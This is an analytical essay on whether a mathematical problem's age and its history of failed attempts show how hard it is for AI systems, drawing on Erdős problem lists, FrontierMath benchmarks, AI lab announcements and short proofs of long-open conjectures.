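The attention also changes the mix of problems left on a list. Suppose that half of the open problems on a list are neglected but easy and half are hard, and that an AI system tries them all, solving half of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Hard problems then make up two thirds of what is left. Each further pass with the same success rate halves the number of easy problems remaining.

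An obvious objection is that lists keep growing. If the compiler replaces every solved problem with a new one that nobody has tried, and half of the new ones are easy too, each sweep has less effect on the list:

| Sweeps | Hard share, no additions | Hard share, list topped up after each sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 89% | 79% |

The additions slow the change but don't stop it. They also make the average misleading for individual problems. After three sweeps, a problem that was on the list from the start has an 89% chance of being hard, while one added in the last top-up has a 50% chance, even if both date from 1960.

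Bloom's list has been growing almost exactly as in the topped-up example. Willems reports that the database gained 229 problems between September 2025 and 17 October 2026, while the number of unresolved problems rose only from 640 to 645. Contributors marked 177 problems as resolved in that time and reopened six, so about 176 problems must have been open when they were added. Up to 27% of the problems open in October 2026 had therefore been on the list for about a year or less.

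The monthly totals fit the idea that the easy problems are running out. Contributors marked 80 problems as resolved from October 2025 to January 2026, 57 from February to May, and 34 from June to September. AI models improved greatly over the year, so the number of solutions should have risen if the remaining problems were no harder. The decline may have other causes. Many of the early changes came from literature searches, which can find each old paper only once. Some people also stopped trying. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no point any more once AI had started to solve them, and Tao has stepped back from the site's community.

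Most of the problems solved so far are outside the part of the list that Bloom values most. He estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved three to five problems of the calibre of the 68 conjectures he chose for FrontierMath Erdős, or about 4–7% of that group. Over roughly the same period, about 22% of the problems that were open on the full list at some point were marked as solved. The comparison is rough because the second figure includes human solutions and rediscovered ones, but Bloom's hope of isolating a hard core required a difference of this size.

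But sweeps also leave behind problems that are neither difficult nor interesting. A question stays open through any number of attempts if nobody can settle it as posed, or if its solution is too tedious for anyone to write out or check. As sweeps remove the solvable problems, these make up a growing share of those still open. Failed attempts alone don't distinguish them from the hard problems, so somebody like Bloom has to read the statements and remove them.

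The core will also change as solvers improve. When a problem survives a sweep, it shows that the system used could not solve it within the budget it had. Surviving GPT-5 in October 2025 was a much easier test than surviving the models of December 2026.

The supply of untested questions from Erdős should eventually run out. He posed thousands before he died, and Bloom has listed about 1,200 of them, though Bloom's list also includes some questions by other people that Erdős liked. Other lists can keep growing. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a growing collection of problems stated in Lean, taken from Bloom's site and Wikipedia but also from recent papers and the website MathOverflow.

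New conjectures of that kind are unlikely to mislead anyone about difficulty, because their dates show that few people have had time to try them. The misleading entries are old questions that a compiler has only just found. A question from a 1965 paper that joins Bloom's list this month is already 61 years old but may never have been attempted. To interpret its age, a reader would also need the date when it joined the list and people started to try it.

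## How AI systems fared on whole lists of open problems

If a problem's age and its failed attempts show how hard it is, AI systems should solve recent problems with few previous attempts more often than old problems with many. Testing this requires a full list of the problems a system tried, including the ones it failed to solve. Such lists are scarce. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom).

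Tao also objected that announcements often omit the cost and the number of attempts, that unpublished prompts may contain guidance from mathematicians, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically given different AI models the same problems.

### Ten successes from an unknown number of attempts

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 show why unreported failures matter. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) calls them "a selection" of results, each of which resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. There is little doubt that the proofs are correct. *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean certificates for all ten, with no step left unproved.

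But OpenAI chose problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, so the ten can't show whether a problem's age affects the model's chance of solving it. The model might solve one in ten problems of every age, or half of the recent ones and one in a hundred of the old ones, and OpenAI could have announced the same ten results in either case. The rule also excludes problems with recent progress, and recent progress is the clearest sign that people are working on a problem. Some of the ten may have gone a decade without progress because they were hard, and others because specialists had moved on.

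OpenAI also didn't disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve, as Willison pointed out. To get ten solutions, the model would have had to try about 22 problems if it solved 45% of them, or about 340 if it solved 3%. At $2,000 a problem, that would cost $44,000 or $680,000, and OpenAI could easily afford either.

Models that people could already use were also able to solve at least one of the ten problems, the question of whether every group is sofic. A group is a set of symmetries with a rule for combining them, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate that rule as closely as one likes. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved that nonsofic groups exist once people asked them in an ordinary chat. The blogger concludes that often nobody had asked a model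 the right question. But people who asked after the announcement had an advantage, because they knew that a proof existed and what the answer was.

### Early studies that counted failures

The DeepMind-led study of 700 Erdős problems in December 2025 was one of the first to publish its failures. Its system, Aletheia, correctly answered 13 of the problems as intended. A month earlier, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Tao and three co-authors, had reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and found a better one in several. These results are useful for judging AlphaEvolve, but they hardly test whether a problem's age is evidence of its difficulty, because many of the tasks asked for a better example or bound. A new record on such a task leaves the problem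 open, and a failure to beat the old record may mean that it is already the best possible.

In 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for proofs in Lean, on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then written in Lean for the Formal Conjectures collection. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that even this small number needs some unpacking. The collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants, so the nine statements came from only seven problems:

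- The agent unambiguously resolved four: #26, #125, #152 and #846.
- For #741, the outcome depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended.
- It settled two of the three parts of #12.
- For #138, it resolved only a variant, which Erdős had also posed.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also took conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and used software to translate them into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom put the number of these conjectures at 492. PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind AI Solves Decades-Old Math Problems*, a machine-written news summary, reports that the system solved 44 conjectures from the encyclopedia. If all 44 belong to that set, the success rate was about 9%, more than three times the rate on the Erdős statements.

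If failed attempts are evidence that a problem is hard, we would expect a difference in this direction, because mathematicians have probably spent much less time on a typical conjecture from the encyclopedia than on a typical Erdős problem. But the encyclopedia's conjectures may also be easier for other reasons, and automatic translation can produce a statement that is easier than the one its author meant.

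### Epoch's 50 problems

Epoch AI hoped that FrontierMath: Open Problems would provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's mathematical successes. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), AI had solved three problems by 31 July 2026, when the benchmark grew to 50. If all three are among the 50, AI had solved 6% of the benchmark.

More solutions followed in August, including a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places. Researchers had already found such tables for every smaller size that is a multiple of four. Epoch AI provisionally credited this solution to AI, although the team was three people and Claude. It first credited the M23 polynomial to humans, because a member of the team that found it said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. In September it introduced the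 label "human + AI" for such cases and updated several problems.

Three of the solved problems, each from a different notability tier, were solved in order of increasing notability. AI solved the hypergraph problem (Moderately Interesting) first, found the description of the 2-adic Galois group (Solid Result) by the end of July, and helped find the M23 polynomial (Major Advance) in August. One would expect this order if more notable problems are harder, but it would occur by chance one time in six, and notability is only loosely connected with difficulty.

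The number of problems in the benchmark has also changed. In March Epoch removed a problem because no solution to it would be publishable. The problem's page describes an AI-generated solution. In July Epoch removed the hypergraph problem, which AI had also solved. Removing solved problems lowers the share that AI has solved and makes the rest of the list look harder. Epoch has removed unsolved problems too, for example when it doubted that its program could recognise a correct answer.

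Epoch AI's website has not shown failed AI attempts since June, so readers can't see there how often models have tried each unsolved problem. Such failures can quickly become outdated anyway. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think failed on the hypergraph problem in January. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, Epoch found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could also solve it at least some of the time.

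### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős is the best-designed test so far of whether difficult problems resist AI. Thomas Bloom chose its problems in August 2026 from the 652 then open on his site, before any of the test runs he and Adamczewski report. They write that he included a problem only if a human proof or disproof would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and that he set no upper limit on difficulty. The list includes many problems with large prizes and many with none.

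The 68 conjectures come from 65 problems, and they aren't fully independent. Three of the conjectures concern the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each value has its own conjecture. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. A single new idea could conceivably answer all seven, although Bloom would find that surprising.

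Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, but they could use Lean, a computer algebra system and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checked whether each submission proved exactly the stated conjecture, or its negation, without extra assumptions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved #1 in the same run, but doing so cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch had charged it at a cheaper model's rates and unintentionally given it almost twice the planned budget. Epoch excluded that solution when it recalculated the costs.

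Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, the model solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | How small can the largest of n whole numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if all its finite parts nearly manage with two? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
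| #126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Does every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occur for some forbidden two-colourable graph? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI puts the cost of all these attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The larger sum works out to about $44,000 per solved problem, and most of it was spent on failed attempts.

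In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. If each attempt had a 1.7% chance of success, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 172 would fail. On the five other problems, which it did solve, the model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. That rate is biased upwards because the five were selected for having at least one success. Even so, the model seems to have had a fair chance on a few of the conjectures and almost none on most of the others.

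### Four thousand problems in one release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats the groups as 372 problems, of which OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. So the model got some result on about 9% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

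Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

The October release answers part of Tao's complaint. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. The average also includes some unusual cases. According to OpenAI, the standard procedure did not produce one paper's proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis forbids them.

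Leech and colleagues also report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models ranked most important. Even if OpenAI's model tried all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the rest of the 4,000. This is the opposite of what the argument from failed attempts would predict if important problems have attracted the most attempts. However, OpenAI may have used more computing power on the top 500, and AI rankings of importance are a poor measure of how many mathematicians tried a problem.

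The totals don't show whether the model was less likely to get a result on older problems. That would require knowing when people first posed both the 372 problems and the roughly 3,600 on which the model got no result.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

It is tempting to line these studies up and read off how hard each list is:

| List | Problems or statements | Solved | Share | Who or what tried |
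|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems, December 2025 | 700 | 13, of which 5 looked new | 2% | Aletheia |
| Erdős statements in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | AlphaProof Nexus |
| Integer-sequence conjectures | 492 | 44 | 9% | AlphaProof Nexus |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, to 31 July 2026 | 50 | 3 | 6% | Any AI system |
| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run | 68 | 2 | 3% | GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all of Epoch's attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% | GPT-6 Astra |
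| FrontierMath Erdős, to 29 October 2026 | 68 | 17 | 25% | Anyone |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9% | An unreleased OpenAI model |

The three rows for FrontierMath Erdős show why this doesn't work. Success rates on the same 68 conjectures were 3%, 7% and 25% within about two months, and four of the five models in the benchmark run scored 0%. The problems didn't change, so the differences came entirely from the solvers, their budgets and the number of attempts. Epoch AI attributes many of the 17 solutions to OpenAI's October release.

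A model's success also depends on the form its answer must take. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model has to find a proof and write it in Lean. The Lean version of OpenAI's unit distance disproof is so long that a model with a $300 budget would probably have failed to write it even if it had found the argument. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, a model need only produce an object that a program can check, which is easier if the object exists but impossible if it doesn't. Experts who read a proof in ordinary language can give credit for a special case or an unfinished step that Lean would reject.

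The lists also differ in how their problems were chosen. Bloom deliberately looked for hard problems, while AlphaProof Nexus was given whatever volunteers had written in Lean, which probably favours questions that are short to state. Solving 3% of Bloom's list is therefore a greater achievement than solving 3% of the Nexus list, but measuring how much greater would require testing the same system on both lists under the same conditions.

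### Obscure problems first

The order in which AI systems solved problems is the best evidence that attempt history predicts difficulty. In late 2025 they mostly found forgotten solutions and answered questions that few people had tried. In January 2026 they solved #728, a minor problem within reach of known methods. In May they resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine considered the first historically significant problem resolved by AI. They found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

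Part of this order would have arisen even if difficulty had played no role, because obscure problems far outnumber famous ones. If about 10% of the open Erdős problems were of the calibre Bloom wanted for his benchmark, 13 problems chosen at random would include none of that calibre about a quarter of the time. So it is not very surprising that the 13 in the December study were all modest.

The totals are stronger evidence. By August 2026, AI had solved only a few problems of that calibre, a much smaller share than people and AI had resolved on the full list. The results of First Proof, a project that used questions from mathematicians' own research, support this too. The mathematicians had already found short proofs but hadn't published them, so the questions had never been on a list of unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, which tested four AI systems,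 seven of the ten questions received at least one passing grade.

The success rate was 70% on the First Proof questions and 3% on Bloom's list, a large gap even allowing for the different models and for referees who accepted proofs in ordinary language. This suggests that remaining unsolved on a list of open problems is evidence of difficulty. It doesn't show that age or failed attempts are the reason, because the First Proof organisers also required a short proof and Bloom chose problems that looked hard.

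By 29 October, 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had also been solved. Including the three to five problems of that calibre that AI had solved earlier, the share resolved was 28–30%, slightly more than the roughly 22% on the full list. The curated problems had also received unusual attention, including attempts on which Epoch spent $220,000. Still, Bloom's judgment of difficulty, which relied partly on how much attention each problem had received, had correctly predicted which problems would take AI longer, though only by months.

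### Age and fame within Bloom's 68

Among the 68 problems, neither age nor fame clearly separates the five that GPT-6 Astra solved from the rest. It solved #1, which dates from 1931 and which Adamczewski and Bloom think was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. Five problems chosen at random from the 68 would have included the oldest about 7% of the time, so this result counts mildly against the idea that the oldest problems are the hardest. The model also solved #548, from 1962, which a collection of Erdős's graph problems described as one of the most tantalising in its field. The easiest of the five for the model was #74, from 1982, for which Erdős had offered up to $500.

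Five solutions are far too few to rule out a link with age, though. If the 68 problems were split into an older and a younger half, all five solutions would come from the younger half about 3% of the time even if age made no difference, and only a split that lopsided would be convincing. With 17 solutions, a split of 12 to 5 would still be only suggestive.

Bloom's selection makes any link with age harder to see. Nearly all the problems are at least 30 years old, and a younger or less famous problem got onto the list only if it seemed hard for some other reason. Similarly, height poorly predicts scoring among professional basketball players, because short players have to be exceptionally good in other ways to turn professional. Age could therefore predict difficulty across all the problems mathematicians pose and still be nearly useless within this list.

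The record of earlier work on the five solved problems fits the outcomes better than the problems' ages do. Adamczewski and Bloom's short summaries mention improved bounds for #1 and proofs of many special cases for #548 and #571, but no such progress for #74 and #126. GPT-6 Astra solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts and the other three in only four out of ten. If earlier work made no difference, the two problems without it would be the two easiest of the five only one time in ten. This is weak evidence that people's failures indicate how hard a problem is for an AI system, although the summaries may leave out earlier work.

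GPT-6 Astra's failures were a poor predictor of what the next system could do. Epoch's attempts left 63 of the 68 conjectures unsolved, and 12 of those had solutions by 29 October. The 172 failures suggest a success rate below 1.7% per attempt. At that rate, one more attempt at each of the 63 would be expected to solve at most about one.

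## Much-attempted problems that had short solutions

Premise 4 of the argument from failed attempts is that if a problem is within human reach, one of the many capable people who try it will probably succeed. Experts failed for decades on each of the first two problems in this table before one person found a short proof using familiar tools. AI systems found similarly short proofs for the other three.

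| Problem | Posed | Proved | Length of the main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian correlation inequality | 1959, in its best-known form 1972 | 2014 | A few pages |
| Sensitivity conjecture | 1992 | 2019 | A page and a half |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | 1970s | 2026 | Under three pages |
| Erdős #119, last part | By 1974 | 2026 | About a page |
| Erdős #1196 | 1966 | 2026 | About a page after editing, plus standard estimates |

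### The Gaussian correlation inequality

Suppose that darts land around the centre of a target in a bell-curve pattern, and that two convex shapes (shapes without dents) are drawn on the target, each symmetrical about that centre. If one shape catches 60% of the darts and the other 50%, then by the Gaussian correlation inequality at least 30% (the product) land in both. The inequality applies in any number of dimensions.

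Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) describes the attempts to prove the Gaussian correlation inequality. Donald Richards, a statistician at Pennsylvania State University, worked on it for 30 years and knew people who had worked on it for 40. Loren Pitt of the University of Virginia proved the two-dimensional case in 1977 but could not prove the general case. Some mathematicians came to suspect that the inequality was false.

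Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician who had given the Gaussian correlation inequality little thought, proved it in July 2014. He had the key idea while brushing his teeth and finished a draft that evening. Royen had spent his career on formulas for drug trials, and he saw that the inequality was part of a broader statement about gamma distributions, which are related to the squares of bell-curve variables. He defined a function of a number C that measures how strongly the variables are correlated. At C = 0 the function equals the product of the events' separate probabilities, and at C = 1 it equals the probability that all the events happen together. He therefore only had to show that the function rises with C, and a classic transformation made its rate of change easy to calculate.

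Experts had been trying ever more sophisticated methods. Pitt said that he was perhaps "overly wedded" to a geometric way of thinking, and that Royen's approach was close to the opposite. However, *The Gaussian Correlation Inequality* (2017), a mathematical blog post, explains that Royen used the same ideas as earlier proofs of special cases, with some key differences.

### The sensitivity conjecture

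A bank might use a rule to approve or reject a loan based on a list of yes-or-no answers. Computer scientists call such a rule a Boolean function. Its sensitivity is the largest number of answers on any one application that would each reverse the decision if changed alone. By 1992, computer scientists knew that many other measures of a Boolean function's complexity were roughly powers of one another. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured that sensitivity was related to these measures in the same way.

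In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson recalls that many of the best people in the field spent months on the problem, and that he spent at least weeks on it himself. Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had shown in 1992 that it would be enough to prove that if someone selects more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, some selected corner must have many selected neighbours.

In three dimensions it is possible to select four of the eight corners with no two of them neighbours, but any fifth corner then has three selected neighbours. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that some selected corner always has at least √n selected neighbours. The proof is short enough to give here, in a simplified version that Shalev Ben-David posted under Aaronson's article:

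1. Write a number on every corner, then replace each number by the sum of its neighbours' numbers, with some of them counted as negative. Huang found a pattern of minus signs for which half of the 2ⁿ dimensions of possible numberings are simply multiplied by √n, and the other half by −√n.
2. The numberings that are zero on every unselected corner fill more than half of the dimensions. They must therefore overlap with the half that is multiplied by √n, so some numbering that isn't zero everywhere belongs to both.
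3. Take the corner where this numbering is largest, ignoring signs. Its neighbours' numbers add up to √n times its own, and none of them is larger, so at least √n of them are not zero. Those neighbours are all selected corners.

Others had missed the pattern of minus signs to use in the matrix that describes which corners are neighbours. Huang told The Emory Wheel, Emory University's student newspaper, that his tools had existed for perhaps 20 to 30 years but were difficult to put together. He first heard of the problem in 2012 and kept returning to it. In 2013 he began to look at eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain numberings. In 2018 he added an old theorem about how eigenvalues change when part of a matrix is removed. He thought of the signs in June 2019 while writing a grant proposal.

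### The cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split off part of the graph. The conjecture is that every graph without bridges has a list of closed loops such that each edge is in exactly two of them. For example, in the graph formed by the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such a list, because every edge borders two faces.

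People had proved the cycle double cover conjecture for many kinds of graph, including every graph that can be drawn on a page without crossings. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits the general proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model took just under an hour, using 64 subagents in parallel.

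Mathematicians already knew that a proof for graphs with exactly three edges at every point would be enough. In the 1970s P. A. Kilpatrick and François Jaeger had also independently shown that one can label every edge of a bridgeless graph with a string of three bits, never 000, so that the labels at each point add up to 000. One adds the labels bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so the three labels at a point could be 100, 010 and 110.

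GPT-5.6's proof replaces each label by a pair of strings that differ by that label, in such a way that every string appears either twice or not at all at each point:

| Edge | Old label | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 000 and 100 |
| Second | 010 | 100 and 110 |
| Third | 110 | 000 and 110 |

If this works across the whole graph, the conjecture follows. The edges whose pair includes 000 form closed loops, because every point has either two of them or none. The same is true of the other seven strings. Each edge has two strings, so it is in exactly two loops.

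The pairs are easy to choose at a single point. Adding any one string to all of them preserves the pattern, so there are eight versions at each point. But the two ends of an edge may require different pairs. Making them agree everywhere means solving a system of linear equations, which has a solution unless some combination of the equations reduces to 0 = 1. The proof shows that in every combination that cancels the unknowns, each edge involved contributes a 1 at both of its ends, and since 1 + 1 = 0, the result is always 0 = 0.

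*A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) presents a version of the proof that Oum considers suitable for advanced undergraduates. It also lists stronger conjectures that remain open. For example, mathematicians believe that five groups of loops are always enough, while the eight strings sort the loops into as many as eight.

### Two Erdős problems

Problem #119 is about an infinite sequence of points on a circle of radius 1. For each n, M_n is the largest possible product of the distances from a point on the circle to the first n points of the sequence. If those n points are evenly spaced, M_n is only 2, but the existing points stay fixed as new ones are added, so they can't be evenly spaced for every n.

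Erdős asked three questions of increasing strength about how large M_n must become. Google DeepMind's collection of problems stated in Lean records that Gerold Wagner answered the first in 1980, by proving that M_n can't stay below a fixed limit. József Beck answered the second in 1991, in a 43-page paper proving that, for some constant c > 0, M_n exceeds n^c infinitely often.

The third question asks whether the average of M_1 to M_n also exceeds n^c for every large n. If it does, Beck's theorem follows, because at least one number in any list is at least as large as the average. An AI-generated proof showed that it does, using about a page of standard harmonic analysis, the study of functions as sums of waves. The papers by Wagner and Beck are evidence of serious work on the first two questions, but they don't show how many people tried the third.

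Problem #1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Each number a in the set adds 1/(a log a) to a total, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is large, the total is at most slightly above 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved an upper limit of about 1.399. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he also tried to prove the full conjecture but got stuck.

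In April 2026, Liam Price gave an Erdős problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, without knowing the problem's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model found a proof in about 80 minutes. The proof was poorly written, and experts had to work out what it meant. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaned-up proof and a second version that is easy to outline.

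The idea is to divide a number repeatedly by randomly chosen factors. From 12, for example, you divide by 3 with probability log 3/log 12 (44%), and by 2 or by 4 with probability log 2/log 12 (28%) each. Reversing this process in a suitable way gives a random increasing chain that starts at 1, in which each number divides the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number from such a chain. For large a, the chance that the chain passes through a is very close to 1/(a log a). Adding these chances over a primitive set gives the expected number of its members in the chain, which is at most 1, so the total Erdős asked about can't be much more than 1.

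Alexeev and colleagues explain that much of the earlier work had implicitly used a different chain, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. That chain alone gives a limit of about 1.78, which is the true maximum for a wider class of sets that the older argument also covers. Anyone using that chain therefore needed extra, more technical arguments to get closer to 1.

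### What the length of a proof measures

A proof's length roughly indicates how long it takes to check, but finding the proof may take far longer. Aaronson understood Huang's proof in about half an hour, and he estimated that the community's combined search had taken hundreds of thousands or millions of times as long. That may be too high, since ten working years of 2,000 hours each would be only 40,000 times as long, but the gap is very large either way.

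A short proof can be hard to find because it depends on several choices that are useful only together. Suppose a proof needs three choices, each with 20 plausible options, and each combination takes a week to try. If nothing shows that a single choice is right, trying all 8,000 combinations would take more than 150 years. If every correct choice produces visible progress, 60 weeks are enough. Huang's search fell between these two cases. He spent five years on eigenvalues without success, but the old theorem he added in 2018 gave him a partial result even without the minus signs.

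A proof's length also depends on what its author can cite. Huang relied on the 1992 result about cubes, and GPT-5.6 relied on the labelling theorem from the 1970s. Oum's more self-contained version of the cycle double cover proof is several pages longer and still assumes two earlier theorems. A short proof therefore shows that a problem was close to known results, which may themselves have been hard to prove.

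These cases are much better evidence against the strong conclusion that a problem is out of human reach. People solved the first two problems in the table, so that conclusion was false for both. The known ingredients of the cycle double cover proof were about 50 years old, and people can follow every step. No idea in it was beyond them, though they might still have needed decades to find the proof.

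### Why experts missed these proofs

One explanation is that everyone took the same wrong approach, which limits what their failures can show about the problem's difficulty. Terence Tao favours this explanation for #1196. He told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that there seemed to have been a mental block. Pitt's remark about his geometric thinking suggests the same explanation for the Gaussian correlation inequality. Richards and others had also been certain that a proof would need bold new ideas, which would have discouraged them from looking for a simple one.

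A second possible explanation is that the solution needed an unfamiliar or unfashionable tool. Pitt thought this mattered too, because Royen "had formulas that enabled him to pull off his magic" and Pitt did not. It explains much less about the cycle double cover conjecture. Jaeger, who helped prove the labelling theorem, surveyed the conjecture in 1985, so at least one leading expert knew both the problem and the main tool. Scientific American describes the AI proof as a combination of methods people had already tried. This looks more like the sensitivity conjecture, where Huang blamed the delay on the difficulty of combining old tools. Aaronson had no compelling explanation for that 30-year delay, but said he had known the relevant methods and "just wasn't thinking in the relevant direction at all".

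The third explanation is a lack of persistence. In its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI told the model not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. But the model found the proof in under an hour, so the instructions may have helped mainly by getting it to start, since models often give up on problems they recognize as open.

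Some people worked on the Gaussian correlation inequality for 30 or 40 years without finding Royen's proof, so lack of persistence can't explain why they missed it. Persistence did matter in Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, since he came back to the problem whenever he learned a new tool. Continuing with the same method would probably have helped him much less.

### How common such problems are

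These five cases can't show how often a much-attempted problem has a short solution, because they attracted attention by surprising people. AI cases may be especially unrepresentative, since a system with a limited budget is likely to find short proofs before long ones. A fair estimate would start from a list of much-attempted problems chosen before anyone solved them, and include those that needed long proofs and those that remain unsolved.

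Even that would probably miss some short proofs, because the first proof of a theorem is often not the shortest. Lichtman needed a 21-page paper to prove Erdős's main conjecture about primitive sets, that the primes have the largest possible total. With the new chains, Alexeev and colleagues prove it in about two pages, using a few estimates from elsewhere in their paper. Experts can also misjudge how much simpler a proof could become. Aaronson wrote that he found it hard to imagine even God proving the sensitivity conjecture more simply than Huang had, but Ben-David then posted his simplification in the comments.

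## Out of human reach, or only not yet reached

The argument from failed attempts ends with a strong conclusion: the problem is probably out of human reach, so a system that solves it exceeds human ability. "Out of reach" can mean at least three things:

- **Unsolved:** no human has solved the problem so far.
- **Over budget:** no human would solve it within a stated amount of time and effort, using stated tools.
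- **Beyond people:** no human could ever find a proof, or follow one that somebody else supplied.

Apart from labelling errors, an attempt history shows directly that a problem is unsolved. It is also good evidence about budgets close to what people have already spent, but the evidence weakens as the budget grows. Take a problem that is 100 years old, and suppose, as in an earlier example, that 10% of new problems are beyond people and the rest follow the falling-rate model with a = 1 and b = 50. If people go on working as before, the chance that they fail to solve it is as follows:

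| Further years of human work | Chance of no solution |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| No limit | 25% |

After a century of failures, the problem almost certainly needs more work than it will get in the next five years, but it is probably not beyond people. The last row depends entirely on the assumed 10%. Someone who starts by assuming that no problem is beyond people would put zero there, however long the failures went on.

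The time allowed matters for easier results too. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of its 67 problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who ran it, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have reached any one of the results after a limited period of work. If each improvement took three months, an expert given a year could reach any one of them, but would need nearly six years for all 23.

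### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles succeeded in 1994. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, recalls the popular picture of Wiles as a lone genius who worked on the problem in an attic for seven years.

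By 1987, Fermat's Last Theorem had gone 350 years without a proof, and Wiles had already started working on it. Under the assumptions behind the table, the chance that it was beyond human reach would have been 47% at that point. If reachable problems were instead resolved at a constant rate of 1% a year, the chance would have been 79%.

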